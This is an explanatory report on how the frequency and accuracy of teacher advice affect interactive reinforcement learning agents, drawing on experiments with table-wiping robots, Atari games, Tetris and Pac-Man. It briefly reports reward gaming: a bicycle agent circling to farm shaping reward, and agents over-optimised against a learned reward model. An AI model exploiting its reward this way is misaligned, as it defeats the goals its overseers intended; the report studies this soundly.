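# How Much and How Accurate Human Advice Should Be in Interactive Reinforcement Learning

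## How an agent learns from rewards and from a person

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. Interactive reinforcement learning adds a teacher, usually a person but sometimes another program, who advises the agent during training. The main reason to add a teacher is to speed up learning. Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022) point out in *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that an agent learning alone may need millions of trials on a hard problem. But advice takes the teacher's time and is sometimes wrong, so its amount and accuracy affect what the agent learns.

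In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) trained a robotic agent to wipe a table. Both the left and right sides of the table are dirty, a cup stands on one of them, and a sponge lies at a resting place called home. The robot works with one hand, so it has to wipe the free side, return the sponge to home, move the cup to the clean side, fetch the sponge and wipe the other side. *Multi-modal Feedback for Affordance-driven Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an earlier version of the task, in which a "parent-like trainer" followed the work and gave audio-visual advice on 30% of the steps. In the 2019 version, the trainer was a second agent that had already learned the task.

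At each step the robot is in a state, which is made up of the four facts it can base a decision on: what the hand holds, where the hand is, where the cup is, and which sides are clean. These combine into 53 states. The robot picks one of seven actions: get, drop, go home, go left, go right, clean, or abort and start again. Finishing the job earns a reward of 1. A mistake that makes the job impossible to continue, such as wiping the spot where the cup stands, earns −1 and ends the attempt. Every other step earns −0.01, which favours short routes. One attempt, from the starting position to success or failure, is called an episode.

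### Values, and how the agent updates them

The agent's policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. To improve its policy, the agent needs to estimate how good an action is in the long run, because an action like fetching the sponge earns no reward itself but is needed to earn one later. This estimate is the action's value, written Q(s, a) for action a in state s. It is the total reward the agent expects after taking a in s, with later rewards counting for less.

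Q-learning, a standard algorithm, corrects these estimates after every step. Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, give the rule as follows:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received and s′ is the state it is now in. The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′, so it is the agent's current estimate of the value of its best next action. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts. The bracketed term is the gap between the new evidence and the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of that gap the update closes.

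Cruz and colleagues used α = 0.3 and γ = 0.9. Suppose the robot values a move at 0.2, makes it, pays the usual 0.01, and finds itself in a state whose best action it values at 0.6. The new evidence is −0.01 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.53. The gap is 0.33, and the value of the move rises to about 0.3. (Their robot in fact learned with SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that replaces the best next action with the one the agent actually takes next, including an advised one.)

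Each update uses information from only one step ahead, so the reward for a clean table at first raises only the value of the last action. Over later episodes, it raises the values of earlier actions, moving back one action at a time. Even the shorter of the two routes through this task has 23 states.

The robot also has to explore, which means trying actions whose value it does not yet know. Agents usually do this with the epsilon-greedy rule, taking the action with the highest Q with probability 1 − ε and a random action with the small probability ε. Cruz and colleagues set ε to 0.1. With seven actions available, the robot then takes the action with the highest Q about 91% of the time and each of the others a little over 1% of the time. Without advice, exploration is slow and often sets the learner back, since a random move with a sponge in hand can easily end the episode. A teacher who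 knows the task can make much of this exploration unnecessary.

### Judging an action or suggesting one

A teacher can help an agent by judging an action after the agent takes it ("that was wrong"), which is called evaluative feedback, or by telling the agent which action to take ("put the sponge back"), which is called action advice. Najar and Chetouani treat both as advice, which they define as any teaching signal that the teacher can communicate without performing the task, so demonstrations don't count. Many papers use "feedback" for either kind.

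Action advice carries more information than evaluative feedback. If the teacher calls one of the robot's seven actions wrong, the robot must keep trying the other six until it is told it has found the right one. If the teacher names the right action, the robot can stop searching in that state, provided the teacher is correct. Action advice can also be converted into evaluative feedback. To compare two learning methods, *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) describes turning a simulated teacher's advice into feedback that is positive if the agent did what the teacher would have advised and negative otherwise. A bare "wrong" cannot be turned into a recommendation in the same way. According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Krening and Feigh compared the two kinds and found that action advice needed less training time and gave users a better experience.

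Evaluative feedback has the advantage of requiring less expertise from the trainer. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) notes that the trainer has to judge behaviour accurately but need not be an expert at performing the task. For example, someone who could not steer a robot arm can still see that it has knocked over a cup.

### What the agent does with "that was wrong"

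Suppose the robot holds the sponge over a dirty, empty side of the table but goes home instead of wiping it, and the trainer says "that was wrong". The designer has to decide where in the learning process to use this remark.

In reward shaping, the trainer's remark becomes extra reward. If "wrong" counts as −1, the step earns −1.01 instead of −0.01, and the Q-learning update treats the whole sum as if it came from the task. Suppose the robot valued going home at 0.4 and the best action available there at 0.5. Without the remark, the value of going home would rise to 0.41; with it, the value falls to 0.11. Later updates can carry the effect back to the moves that led to this one. The agent now maximises the task's reward plus the trainer's, rather than the task's reward alone.

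In policy shaping, the reward stays at −0.01 and the value still moves to 0.41, but the trainer's remark influences which action the agent chooses. In a simple method called action biasing, the agent keeps a separate record H(s, a) of what the trainer has said about each action. It picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + βH(s, a), where the weight β sets how much the trainer's opinion counts. As β shrinks over time, the agent relies more on its Q-values, which are shaped only by the task. Action advice influences the choice even more directly, because the agent performs the advised action and learns from the result. Najar and Chetouani call this last method decision biasing, while Cruz and colleagues call it policy shaping. This report uses "policy shaping" for both methods because neither changes the reward.

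The difference matters partly because nobody knows how many points of reward "wrong" is worth. In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues tested reward shaping on small versions of two video games, making each piece of feedback worth 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points. The best value was 100 in Pac-Man and 1 in Frogger. Their algorithm, Advise, avoids converting feedback into points by treating each label as evidence about which action is best.

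The other reason is that extra reward can become a goal in itself. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recounts the standard example of a bicycle-riding agent that earned shaping reward for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly. Theorists prevent this by giving every state s a fixed score Φ(s) and setting the extra reward for moving from s to s′ to γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Moving to a better state then adds reward and moving back subtracts it, so over an episode, apart from discounting, only the scores of the first and last states affect the total extra reward. Under the standard assumptions, extra reward of this form leaves the best policy unchanged. A trainer's remarks may not follow this formula, and Griffith and colleagues point out that feedback violates the condition when it is infrequent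 or at times inconsistent with the best policy.

### TAMER and learned reward models

A more radical option is to drop the task's reward. Knox and Stone (2009) proposed this in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* and called it TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". A TAMER agent learns to predict how the trainer will rate each action, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

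At each time step, the agent checks whether the trainer has given any feedback since the last one. If so, it compares that feedback with its own prediction and adjusts the predictor to reduce the error. If not, it skips the adjustment, because the trainer may have looked away, or may be satisfied and have left. The agent then predicts the feedback for every available action in the current state and takes the action with the highest prediction. The predictor uses features of the state and action, so a single "wrong" from the trainer also lowers the prediction for similar situations the trainer has never commented on.

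Q-learning adds up future reward, but TAMER does not add up future feedback. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already considered what an action will lead to. For example, a trainer approves of fetching the sponge because the agent will need it for wiping later. The approval can therefore serve as a direct label on the action, which mostly removes the hard problem of tracing a late reward back to its causes. They also did not need random exploration in the two tasks they tested. If a trainer keeps disapproving of an action, the feedback the agent predicts for it eventually falls below that for another action, and the agent switches. This fails when the trainer doesn't know about the better action. Labels are also harder to assign when the agent takes several steps per second, because a person can't react to each one in time.

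In both tasks, people without special training taught TAMER agents a good policy in fewer episodes than agents learning alone needed. But a pure TAMER agent depends on its trainer, with no other source to check against. The kitchen robot, which learns from both rewards and a person, can discover through its own failures that some advice was bad.

An agent can also learn from a person's comparisons. The person sees two attempts at a task, or two answers to a question, and says which is better. A program uses many such judgements to fit a reward model, a function that scores each attempt. It adjusts the model until the preferred attempt in each pair tends to score higher. The agent then trains with those scores as its reward. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, give ChatGPT as the best-known example. The reward model can score far more attempts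 than any person could read, so a limited number of human judgements guides a very large amount of training.

### Putting numbers on advice

Researchers describe advice with a few quantities so they can study its effect. Its frequency, L, is the probability that the agent receives advice at a given step. Its accuracy, C, which many papers call consistency, is the probability that a piece of advice agrees with the best policy. Griffith and colleagues used both measures. Cruz and colleagues added obedience, the probability that the agent follows advice it has received. When obedience is zero, the agent learns as it would without advice.

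These three probabilities multiply. Over 20 steps with L = 0.25, the robot receives about five pieces of advice. If C = 0.8, about one of the five is wrong. If obedience is 0.5, the robot follows the wrong advice half the time.

Some researchers instead set an advice budget, a fixed limit on how many times the teacher may give advice. Someone must then decide when to give it, whereas under a given L the advice comes at random moments throughout training.

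The same value of C or L can mean different things in different papers. With right-or-wrong labels, C = 0.5 carries no information, and an agent that knew C was 0.2 would do better to believe the opposite of each label. When the advice names one of seven actions, a random guess is right only one time in seven, so advice with C = 0.5 is still useful. In the robot-arm experiments of Harnack and colleagues, the frequency L is the chance that the teacher checks the agent's last move. The teacher intervenes only if that move was a mistake, so the same L produces fewer interventions as the agent improves.

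### Teachers made of software

Most of the evidence on L and C comes from simulated teachers, which are programs that stand in for a person. Griffith and colleagues labelled the best action in every state by hand and had a program report those labels at a frequency and accuracy they chose. Cruz and colleagues used trained agents as teachers. Harnack and colleagues used a rule that counts any move taking the robot's hand further from its target as a mistake.

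There are strong practical reasons to use a simulated user instead of a person. Each experiment at the table trained 100 agents for 3,000 episodes each, and no volunteer would sit through 300,000 episodes. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) warns that tests with only a handful of people can lead to false conclusions by chance. In *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) point out that people who are brought back for more tests get to know the agent, which changes their advice. Researchers also can't ask a person to be right exactly 80% of the time.

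Simulated teachers leave out most of the characteristics of human advice. Harnack and colleagues list delays, bias, gaps in knowledge and changes in what the teacher means, along with varying accuracy and availability. One remedy is to give the simulation rates measured in people. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave its "realistic" simulated judge the figures from a human trial on a simple driving task, where evaluative advice was right 48% of the time and was given on 27% of steps.

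Rates alone don't show where the mistakes occur, though. A program that flips a coin before each label makes random errors, which average out with repetition. A person who misunderstands one part of the task makes the same error there every time, so repetition reinforces it. Software can have this fault too. For example, the distance rule always labels a move away from the target as bad, even when an arm has to make that move to get round an obstacle.

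How far results carry over to people is unclear, partly because few researchers have checked. According to a review cited in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), fewer than half of the algorithms for learning from preferences proposed between 2012 and 2024 were tried on anyone other than their authors. The same paper tested its method with eight participants. Unlike the simulated teacher, they often gave different ratings to attempts that had earned similar rewards, but training on their ratings instead of simulated ones changed the method's performance only slightly. This is encouraging for that method, but eight people is a small sample.

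### Three ways for advice to fail

Under-training occurs when advice is too sparse, or stops too soon, for the agent to learn the task in the time it has. Over-training occurs when the agent receives so much advice, or optimises so hard against it, that it learns less about the task itself. Papers in this field describe these two effects more often than they name them. Harnack and colleagues, for instance, use neither term, but they report a conjecture that agents may never get good enough at very complex tasks without feedback. They also suspect that policy shaping can reduce exploration so much that the agent performs well only close to what its teacher showed it.

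Misleading feedback steers the agent towards behaviour worse than it would have learned alone, or worse than the teacher wants. It overlaps with wrong feedback but is not the same. A single wrong remark about the sponge may do no lasting harm if the robot later tries the other action and finds that it works. The bicycle went in circles because the agent was rewarded for progress, even though each reward looked sensible when the agent earned it.

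## Too little advice

An agent that gets little advice often learns slowly, but so does one that gets none. To tell whether advice was too scarce, researchers have to compare the agent with an unadvised one, and ideally with one that had more advice, over the same training time. An unadvised agent that reaches the advised agent's level a little later was only slow, but if it is still far behind when training ends, the lack of advice has left it under-trained.

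*Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2020) compares advised and unadvised agents in simplified versions of five Atari games. Each agent trained for 1.5 million steps, and the advised agents could ask a trained agent what to do up to 50,000 times. In Space Invaders, the unadvised agent finished with a score of about 125 and the advised agents with 126 to 129. Averaged over all of training, the advised agents scored 17–20% more because they improved sooner. The unadvised agent therefore had enough training but learned more slowly. In Seaquest, a more complicated submarine game, the unadvised agent finished with a score of 5 and the advised agents with 32 to 43.

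An agent can receive advice and still be under-trained. The same paper describes a small grid in which the agent must get past pits to a goal within 50 steps and earns no reward until it arrives. One agent asked for advice on a random half of its steps until it had made 5,000 requests, about a tenth of the way through training. It did no better than the unadvised agent. With 50,000 requests it did better, but still poorly. Another agent made its 5,000 requests on consecutive steps at the start and learned the task reasonably well. How much advice an agent needs therefore depends partly on when it gets the advice.

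### How many states go without advice

When advice comes at random with frequency L, the probability that an agent gets no advice in n visits to a state is (1 − L)ⁿ. For ten visits, this is 0.35 at L = 0.1 and 0.06 at L = 0.25. If the table-wiping robot visited each of its 53 states ten times, it would get no advice in 18 or 19 of them at L = 0.1 and in about 3 at L = 0.25. Doubling L to 0.5 would cover those 3 states, but it would take twice as much of the teacher's time.

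In practice, an agent visits some states more often than others. A state visited only twice has a 0.81 probability of having received no advice at L = 0.1, and 0.56 at L = 0.25. For a 95% chance of receiving advice at least once in a state, the agent needs 29 visits at L = 0.1 and 11 at L = 0.25. States late in a task are the least likely to receive advice, because an inexperienced agent's episodes usually end before it reaches them.

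This calculation can be too optimistic because it counts a state as covered after one piece of advice. A single "wrong" rules out only one of the robot's seven actions. Even after a correct suggestion, the agent may not repeat the action if it simply carries it out and learns from the result, since one update moves the action's value only part of the way to its target. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, found that an agent that starts out overrating untried actions tries them before it repeats the advised one. They therefore gave their agents low starting values, which let the agents benefit much more from advice.

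The sum can also be too pessimistic. An agent that uses a neural network or a set of features applies what it learns in one state to similar states, so one piece of advice can cover many states. This is essential in a large or continuous state space, because the agent rarely returns to exactly the same state.

### Why advice runs short

A teacher has more to cover in a larger problem. Torrey and Taylor tested this indirectly with Mountain Car, a standard task where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Some agents saw the car's position and speed on a coarse grid, and others on a fine grid with twice as many features. Without advice, the coarse-grid agents took about 100 episodes to learn and the fine-grid agents about 300. With the same 100 pieces of advice, the fine-grid agents gained more, and their best teachers spread the advice over about 20 episodes,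 compared with 10 for the coarse-grid agents. This suggests that advice helps more in a larger problem, but not how much more advice is needed, because both groups received the same amount.

Human trainers also give less feedback as training goes on. An early example is Cobot, a chat agent that learned from the rewards and punishments of people in an online text world. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, by Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, cites the Cobot study's finding that people stopped giving positive rewards once the agent appeared to have learned.

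Peng, Loftin and colleagues, in *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, saw a similar decline when 30 online workers trained a virtual dog to follow commands such as "move the red bag to the blue room". In 70.4% of the 54 tasks that workers trained more than once, they gave less explicit feedback as they went on. Success explains much of the drop, because in 84% of cases the dog had reached the goal in the session before the feedback fell. Tiredness may explain some of the rest, since people did 37% less training when the dog moved slowly.

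A trainer who stops correcting an agent because it seems to be doing well may stop too early. She can judge only the behaviour she has seen, which is mostly in states the agent visits often. Rarely visited states are the least likely to have received any advice, and she may not be able to tell them from states the agent has mastered.

### What silence means

When a trainer gives no feedback, she may approve, disapprove or not be looking. TAMER agents usually don't learn from time steps without feedback, but an ordinary reinforcement learning agent that takes the trainer's feedback as its reward treats silence as a reward of zero. Silence then changes the agent's estimate of an action in ways that have little to do with what the trainer thought. The estimate falls if the agent expected praise and rises if it expected a reprimand.

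Peng and colleagues describe an algorithm, Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning or SABL, that interprets silence according to the trainer's habits. It assumes that the trainer first decides whether the action was correct, and gets this wrong with probability ε. If she thinks the action was correct, she stays silent with probability μ⁺. If she thinks it was incorrect, she stays silent with probability μ⁻. The chance of silence is then:

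after a correct action: (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

after an incorrect action: (1 − ε)μ⁻ + εμ⁺

Suppose a trainer misjudges one action in ten, usually praises good actions (μ⁺ = 0.1) and rarely punishes bad ones (μ⁻ = 0.9). She is silent after 18% of correct actions and 82% of incorrect ones, so her silence is fairly strong evidence of a mistake. For a trainer who usually punishes but rarely praises, these percentages are reversed and silence suggests approval. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, silence carries no information.

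Silence is weaker evidence of a mistake when the trainer is sometimes inattentive. If the first trainer looks away half the time, she is silent after 59% of correct actions and 91% of incorrect ones. Silence is then only 1.5 times as common after an incorrect action as after a correct one, down from 4.6 times.

SABL chooses the policy that makes the trainer's whole record of praise, punishment and silence most probable. It must be given μ⁺ and μ⁻ in advance. A second version, I-SABL, infers them by weighting every possible strategy by how well it fits the record. Situations in which the agent already knows the right action are especially useful, because if the trainer tends to stay silent after correct actions there, her silence elsewhere probably means approval too. Peng and colleagues report that in simple tasks, where each situation calls for one action and nothing carries over to the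 next, algorithms of this kind could outperform ones that ignored the trainer's strategy. College students, dog trainers and online workers trained agents successfully in this setting.

Both versions assume that a trainer's habits stay the same throughout a session. The study with the virtual dog casts doubt on this, because 26 of the 30 workers changed strategy at least once. In about four-fifths of the training sessions, people commented on fewer than half of the correct actions and fewer than half of the incorrect ones. In the team's earlier dog-training task, most people tended to praise and punish explicitly. Peng and colleagues think people ignored the new dog's good behaviour because it often behaved correctly without any reward. When people changed strategy on a task they had trained before, they mostly switched to giving less feedback. An agent that had inferred its trainer's habits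 early on could then misinterpret her later silence.

Cederborg and colleagues tested what happens when an agent always interprets silence the same way. They asked 26 volunteers to judge videos of Pac-Man on two game boards, using one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. On average, people stayed silent on 30% of the actions. The agent then learned the game with the Advise algorithm. The researchers set the algorithm to treat each label as 70% likely to be right. With this setting, one approving label raises the estimated probability that an action is good from 0.5 to 0.7, and so does silence if the agent treats it as approval.

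On both boards, the agents that treated silence as approval did best. The researchers also tried to control what silence meant by telling half of the volunteers that Pac-Man would take it as approval and the other half that Pac-Man would take it as criticism. Everyone then judged mirror images of the videos they had already seen, so that both sets of judgements covered the same moves without people recognising them. On the harder board, the average score over 1,000 games was 354 without a teacher, 413 with the original, open-ended instructions, 371 when volunteers were told that silence meant approval, and 410 when they were told that it meant criticism. Even in the last group, the agent learned better if it treated silence as approval.

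A simpler explanation than a human tendency to approve in silence is that the videos showed the researchers' own moves, which were much better than random ones. The agent did better when the team replaced the human judgements with "good" for every move than when they replaced them with "bad". Treating silence as approval therefore pushed the agent towards sensible moves, whatever the volunteers had meant. The same rule could do harm with a beginner's moves, most of which are poor.

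### Spending a fixed budget

Torrey and Taylor compared four rules for spending an advice budget, using trained agents as teachers. Under early advising, the teacher advises at every step until the budget is gone. Importance advising saves the budget for states in which the choice matters. The teacher measures this by the gap between its best and worst action values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

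The teacher advises only if the gap between the values of the best and worst available actions reaches a threshold t. Suppose the table-wiping robot is holding the sponge and can choose between a move worth 0.5 and one that ends the attempt, worth −1. The gap is 1.5, so advice could prevent a serious error. If all its options are worth between 0.45 and 0.5, the gap is only 0.05 and the teacher can save its advice.

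In mistake correcting, the student announces its next action, and the teacher gives advice only if the state is important and the action is also wrong. This avoids advising a student that was about to act correctly, but it requires extra communication at every step. Predictive advising needs no announcement because the teacher watches the student and trains a classifier to predict its next action. The teacher intervenes if the predicted action is wrong.

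In Pac-Man, the teachers could give advice 1,000 times, about half the number of steps in one well-played game, while their students trained for 1,000 games. For students that used a simple set of features, every rule beat learning alone. Mistake correcting and predictive advising did best, followed by importance advising and then early advising. Students with a better set of features could reach higher scores but had more to learn. The other three rules helped them, but early advising gave no significant benefit over no advice. Their best teachers also made the advice last longer under those three rules, about 20 games with importance advising, 60 with predictive advising and 100 with mistake correcting.

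Predictive advising depends on how accurately a classifier predicts the student's actions. It matched mistake correcting for the simple students, whose actions the classifier predicted correctly 79% of the time. When the teacher and student used different features and accuracy fell to 61%, it did slightly worse than importance advising. In Mountain Car, where the classifier was right only about half the time, it was often no better than early advising.

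These results make the rules look slightly better than they are, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each teacher-student pair and reported the best. A person also has no table of action values for calculating I(s). Still, many people can tell when a wrong move would have serious consequences, and trainers who comment only on bad actions are roughly following the rule of waiting for a mistake.

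The rules also assume that the teacher's goal matches the student's reward. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Action Advising with Different Rewards*, removed this assumption. Their teacher learned under one reward and then advised a student learning under another. It watched the student, collected data and adjusted its own reward function accordingly. They report better results and faster learning in a grid world, a skiing game and Pac-Man. Advice meant for a different task helps little, whatever the budget, so this matters wherever a teacher is used for more than one task.

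### Letting the agent ask

A teacher who chooses when to give advice has to watch all the time and cannot see what the student doesn't know. The student can instead ask for help when it is unsure or when a state is new to it. Ilhan and colleagues compared several ways of doing this.

The uncertainty rule uses a network with adjustable noise in its last layers. The more the noise changes the estimated value of the agent's highest-valued action, the less certain the agent is and the more likely it is to ask for advice. The state-novelty rule uses two extra networks that start with random weights. The first never changes, and the second learns to reproduce the first's output for the states the agent trains on. The second network's error is therefore small for familiar states and large for new ones. Dividing this error by a threshold gives the probability of asking.

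Both rules have a weakness if the teacher arrives late. After an agent has trained alone for a while, its surroundings become familiar and its estimates settle, even if it has learned the task badly. Neither rule then leads it to ask for advice. Ilhan and colleagues' rule, advice novelty, measures error the same way as state novelty but updates the second network only when the agent receives advice. A state therefore counts as new until a teacher has advised the agent in that state or a similar one.

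In the grid task, the teacher was absent for the first 25,000 of 100,000 steps. When it arrived, agents using advice novelty learned from it, but those using uncertainty or state novelty did not. The rules differed less in the five Atari-style games, where the teacher was present from the start. The table gives the average final score with a budget of 50,000, relative to early advising.

| When the agent gets advice | Final score relative to early advising |
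|---|---|
| Never | −35.0% |
| At random | +5.6% |
| When uncertain | +9.7% |
| When the state is new | +17.0% |
| When the advice would be new | +20.3% |

The averages don't show how much the results differed between games. In Asterix, random advising scored 16 and early advising 24, perhaps because the agent had to follow the teacher for many steps in a row to make progress. In Breakout, random advising scored 87 and early advising only 60. The paddle has little to do once the ball is in the air, so much of an unbroken run of advice is wasted. The researchers also had to tune the asking thresholds separately for each game, which is hard if every trial run needs a teacher.

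Later work has tried to measure more accurately when a state is new. In *Agent-Aware Training for Agent-Agnostic Action Advising in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue that an agent's own uncertainty is unreliable because the agent is still a poor learner, while novelty measures that ignore the agent waste advice on states it already handles well. Their method, A7, trains a separate network to predict the features of the next state from the current state and the agent's action. It then compares the features of each new state with the average for past states, and the agent asks for advice if the distance exceeds a given percentile of recent distances, so nobody has to set the threshold by hand for each task. In the version published in 2025, Wei and colleagues report that A7 beat earlier methods by a wide margin on a grid world, a lunar landing task and six Atari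 games. A7 also gives the agent extra reward for advised actions, so some of the gain may come from reward shaping rather than better timing.

In nearly all of these experiments, the teacher is a program that answers at once and never tires. A person who took three seconds over each of 25,000 requests would need about 21 hours. Better timing reduces the number of answers an agent needs, but at these budgets the number is still too high for most human teachers.

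### Storing advice and using it again

Most agents follow a piece of advice once and then discard it. An agent that stores the advice can reuse it each time it returns to the same state. In *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2021), agents had a budget of 25,000 pieces of advice over 5 million steps, enough to cover 0.5% of the steps. Each agent recorded every state in which it received advice, along with the advised action, and used this record to train a second network to imitate the teacher.

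The imitating network also estimates its uncertainty by making the same prediction 100 times with different parts switched off and measuring how much the answers vary. The agent asks the teacher if the variation is above a threshold, and otherwise can follow the advice the network predicts the teacher would give. The agent sets the threshold automatically so that the variation falls below it for about 90% of the stored examples the network predicts correctly. It can reuse predicted advice in half of the episodes at first and in a tenth of them later, which leaves it time to practise its own policy.

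The table gives average final scores over three runs in full versions of five Atari games. The last column shows how often the reused advice matched the advice the teacher would have given.

| Game | No advice | Early advice, no reuse | Stored and reused advice | Agreement with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 1,066 | 1,131 | 1,184 | 74% |
| Freeway | 32.0 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 95% |
| Pong | 1.0 | 3.7 | 11.8 | 80% |
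| Q\*bert | 3,155 | 2,278 | 3,814 | 93% |
| Seaquest | 4,496 | 6,538 | 8,614 | 75% |

Agents reused advice on 5–18% of steps, or roughly 10 to 36 times as many steps as the advice budget covered. In Seaquest, a quarter of the reused advice differed from what the teacher would have said, yet the agent scored nearly twice as much as the one with no advice. Plentiful, moderately accurate advice helped more there than a small amount directly from the teacher. In Q\*bert, an agent that reused advice only during its early, exploratory phase scored about 2,400, below the agent with no advice, while one that reused it for longer scored about 3,800. Each game had only three runs, and the Q\*bert scores varied by several hundred points between runs, so the exact ranking is less certain than the general pattern.

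An agent that stores advice also stores the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher is right 80% of the time, makes random errors, and advises the agent on ten visits to the same state. Without storage, about two of the ten suggestions are wrong, and the other eight outweigh them. If the agent stores the first suggestion and reuses it on every visit, there is a one in five chance that the suggestion is wrong, in which case a random error becomes a systematic one, repeated on all ten visits.

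Applying stored advice to other states adds another source of error. In *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments*, Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley (2021) sorted states into clusters and stored one advised action for each. When the agent had no new advice, it reused the stored action with a probability that started at 80% and fell over time. They tested this on a cart that must balance a pole by moving left or right, using only three clusters for all possible positions and speeds of the cart and pole. With clusters this large, even perfect advice for one state is likely to be wrong for some others in the same cluster. The researchers acknowledge that keeping advice for a long time with so few clusters would make it less accurate.

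In a cart task with only two possible moves, agents that stored advice settled on a good policy about 100 episodes earlier than agents that did not. The simulated adviser spoke on 47% of steps and was right 95% of the time, figures the researchers took from a human trial. The gain was smaller in a simulated robot navigation task. In the cart task, agents with a poor adviser, who spoke on 24% of steps and was right 47% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss, did worse than agents with no advice, whether or not they stored it. Because both kinds of agent did worse, the experiment doesn't show how much harm came from storing the advice. The researchers also tested no accuracy between 47% and 95%. Letting stored advice expire limits the damage, and an agent can also try to detect which advice was wrong.

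### Getting trainers to give more

Another approach is to persuade people to give more feedback. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues first tested whether trainers give less feedback because they know the agent is learning. They told some people that they were teaching an agent to play Tetris and others that they were only criticising a recording. The two groups gave similar amounts of feedback and produced similar agents, so deceiving trainers did not help.

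In the next experiment, the agent deliberately played worse when feedback became less frequent. This was meant to make the trainer notice and respond, giving the agent more to learn from. For comparison, some agents always played the move they estimated to be best, and others played badly at times unrelated to their own trainer's feedback.

Across all trainers, agents that misbehaved did not receive significantly more feedback. When the researchers looked only at people who had trained a reasonably good agent, they found that the 10 whose agents reacted to them gave more feedback than the 16 whose agents always played their best move, but the difference was of marginal significance (p < 0.1). Agents that always played their best move learned significantly better than both kinds of misbehaving agent. The researchers tested every agent afterwards with the misbehaviour turned off, so the bad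 moves themselves did not lower the scores. They suggest that the extra feedback taught the agents to tell poor moves from terrible ones, which did not help them pick the best move from several good ones. Frustrated trainers may also have given worse feedback.

In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues tried a gentler method with 51 people, who trained TAMER agents to play Tetris over the internet for up to a week. One group saw only the game, while the other two also saw a bar chart of either the agent's scores or its uncertainty. Uncertainty was the distance from the current state to the nearest three states in which the agent had already received feedback, so any feedback, right or wrong, lowered the uncertainty shown.

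| Display | Feedback relative to game only | Average final score (lines cleared) |
|---|---|---|
| Game only | 1.0 | 927 |
| Agent's scores | 1.7 times | 1,242 |
| Agent's uncertainty | 3.9 times | 645 |

The uncertainty chart drew the most feedback, but its agents performed worst. The increases in feedback were statistically significant, but the differences in final score were not (p = 0.27 for the score chart and p = 0.24 for the uncertainty chart), because agents varied widely within each group. Nearly four times as much feedback therefore brought no detectable benefit, but the results don't establish that it did harm.

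Li and colleagues suspected that people were giving feedback to lower the bar on the uncertainty chart. To test this, they took the records of trainers who had seen only the game and added random praise or criticism to some of the moves that had received no feedback. When they did this for a quarter of those moves, the retrained agents' final scores and average uncertainty came close to those of the group with the chart. The match was weaker later in training, when the chart group's behaviour looked more like random feedback on half of the moves without feedback. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because other kinds of poor feedback might have had a similar effect.

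The extra feedback was also less valuable because of its timing. The agents made nearly all their progress in the first 600 moves, but people watching the uncertainty chart kept giving feedback for thousands more. Counting feedback gives all these judgements equal weight, and so does the coverage sum, which records only whether a state has received advice. Researchers can make a simulated teacher give advice more often without changing its accuracy, but pushing people for more feedback can lower accuracy by leading them to guess when they are unsure and would otherwise give none.

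## Too much advice

Advice can over-train an agent in three ways, and each needs a different test. First, advice can leave the agent too few chances to try other actions. Researchers test for this by giving similar agents different amounts of advice and scoring them with the advice switched off. Second, the agent can become dependent on a teacher who later stops helping. To test for this, researchers compare the agent's performance with and without advice, or change the task. Third, when a reward model replaces the teacher, long training can push the agent towards behaviour that the model scores too highly. Researchers test for this by continuing to train against the model and measuring quality by a separate standard.

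### Advice that crowds out exploration

In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025), the agent follows any action advice it receives, so it uses epsilon-greedy exploration only on steps without advice.

The table-wiping robot has seven actions. On each visit to a state, it has a (1 − L) × ε/7 chance of trying any particular action that the teacher doesn't advise and the robot doesn't rate highest. With ε = 0.1, that comes to 10.7 tries per 1,000 visits at L = 0.25, 1.4 at L = 0.9 and none at L = 1.

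If the robot tries an action only a few times, its estimate of the action's value can be badly wrong. Suppose the teacher always advises an action worth 0.5, while another action is worth 0.6 but starts with an estimate of 0. At a learning rate of 0.3, each try closes 30% of the remaining gap. The estimate rises to 0.18, 0.31, 0.39, 0.46, just under 0.50 and finally 0.53, so the robot needs six tries to learn that the second action is better.

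| Frequency of advice (L) | Tries per 1,000 visits | Average visits needed for six tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3 | 420 |
| 0.25 | 10.7 | 560 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 4,200 |
| 1 | 0 | never |

Cruz and colleagues trained each robot for 3,000 episodes. If a robot visited this state once per episode, it would probably not discover the better action during training at L = 0.9, but it almost certainly would at L = 0.25.

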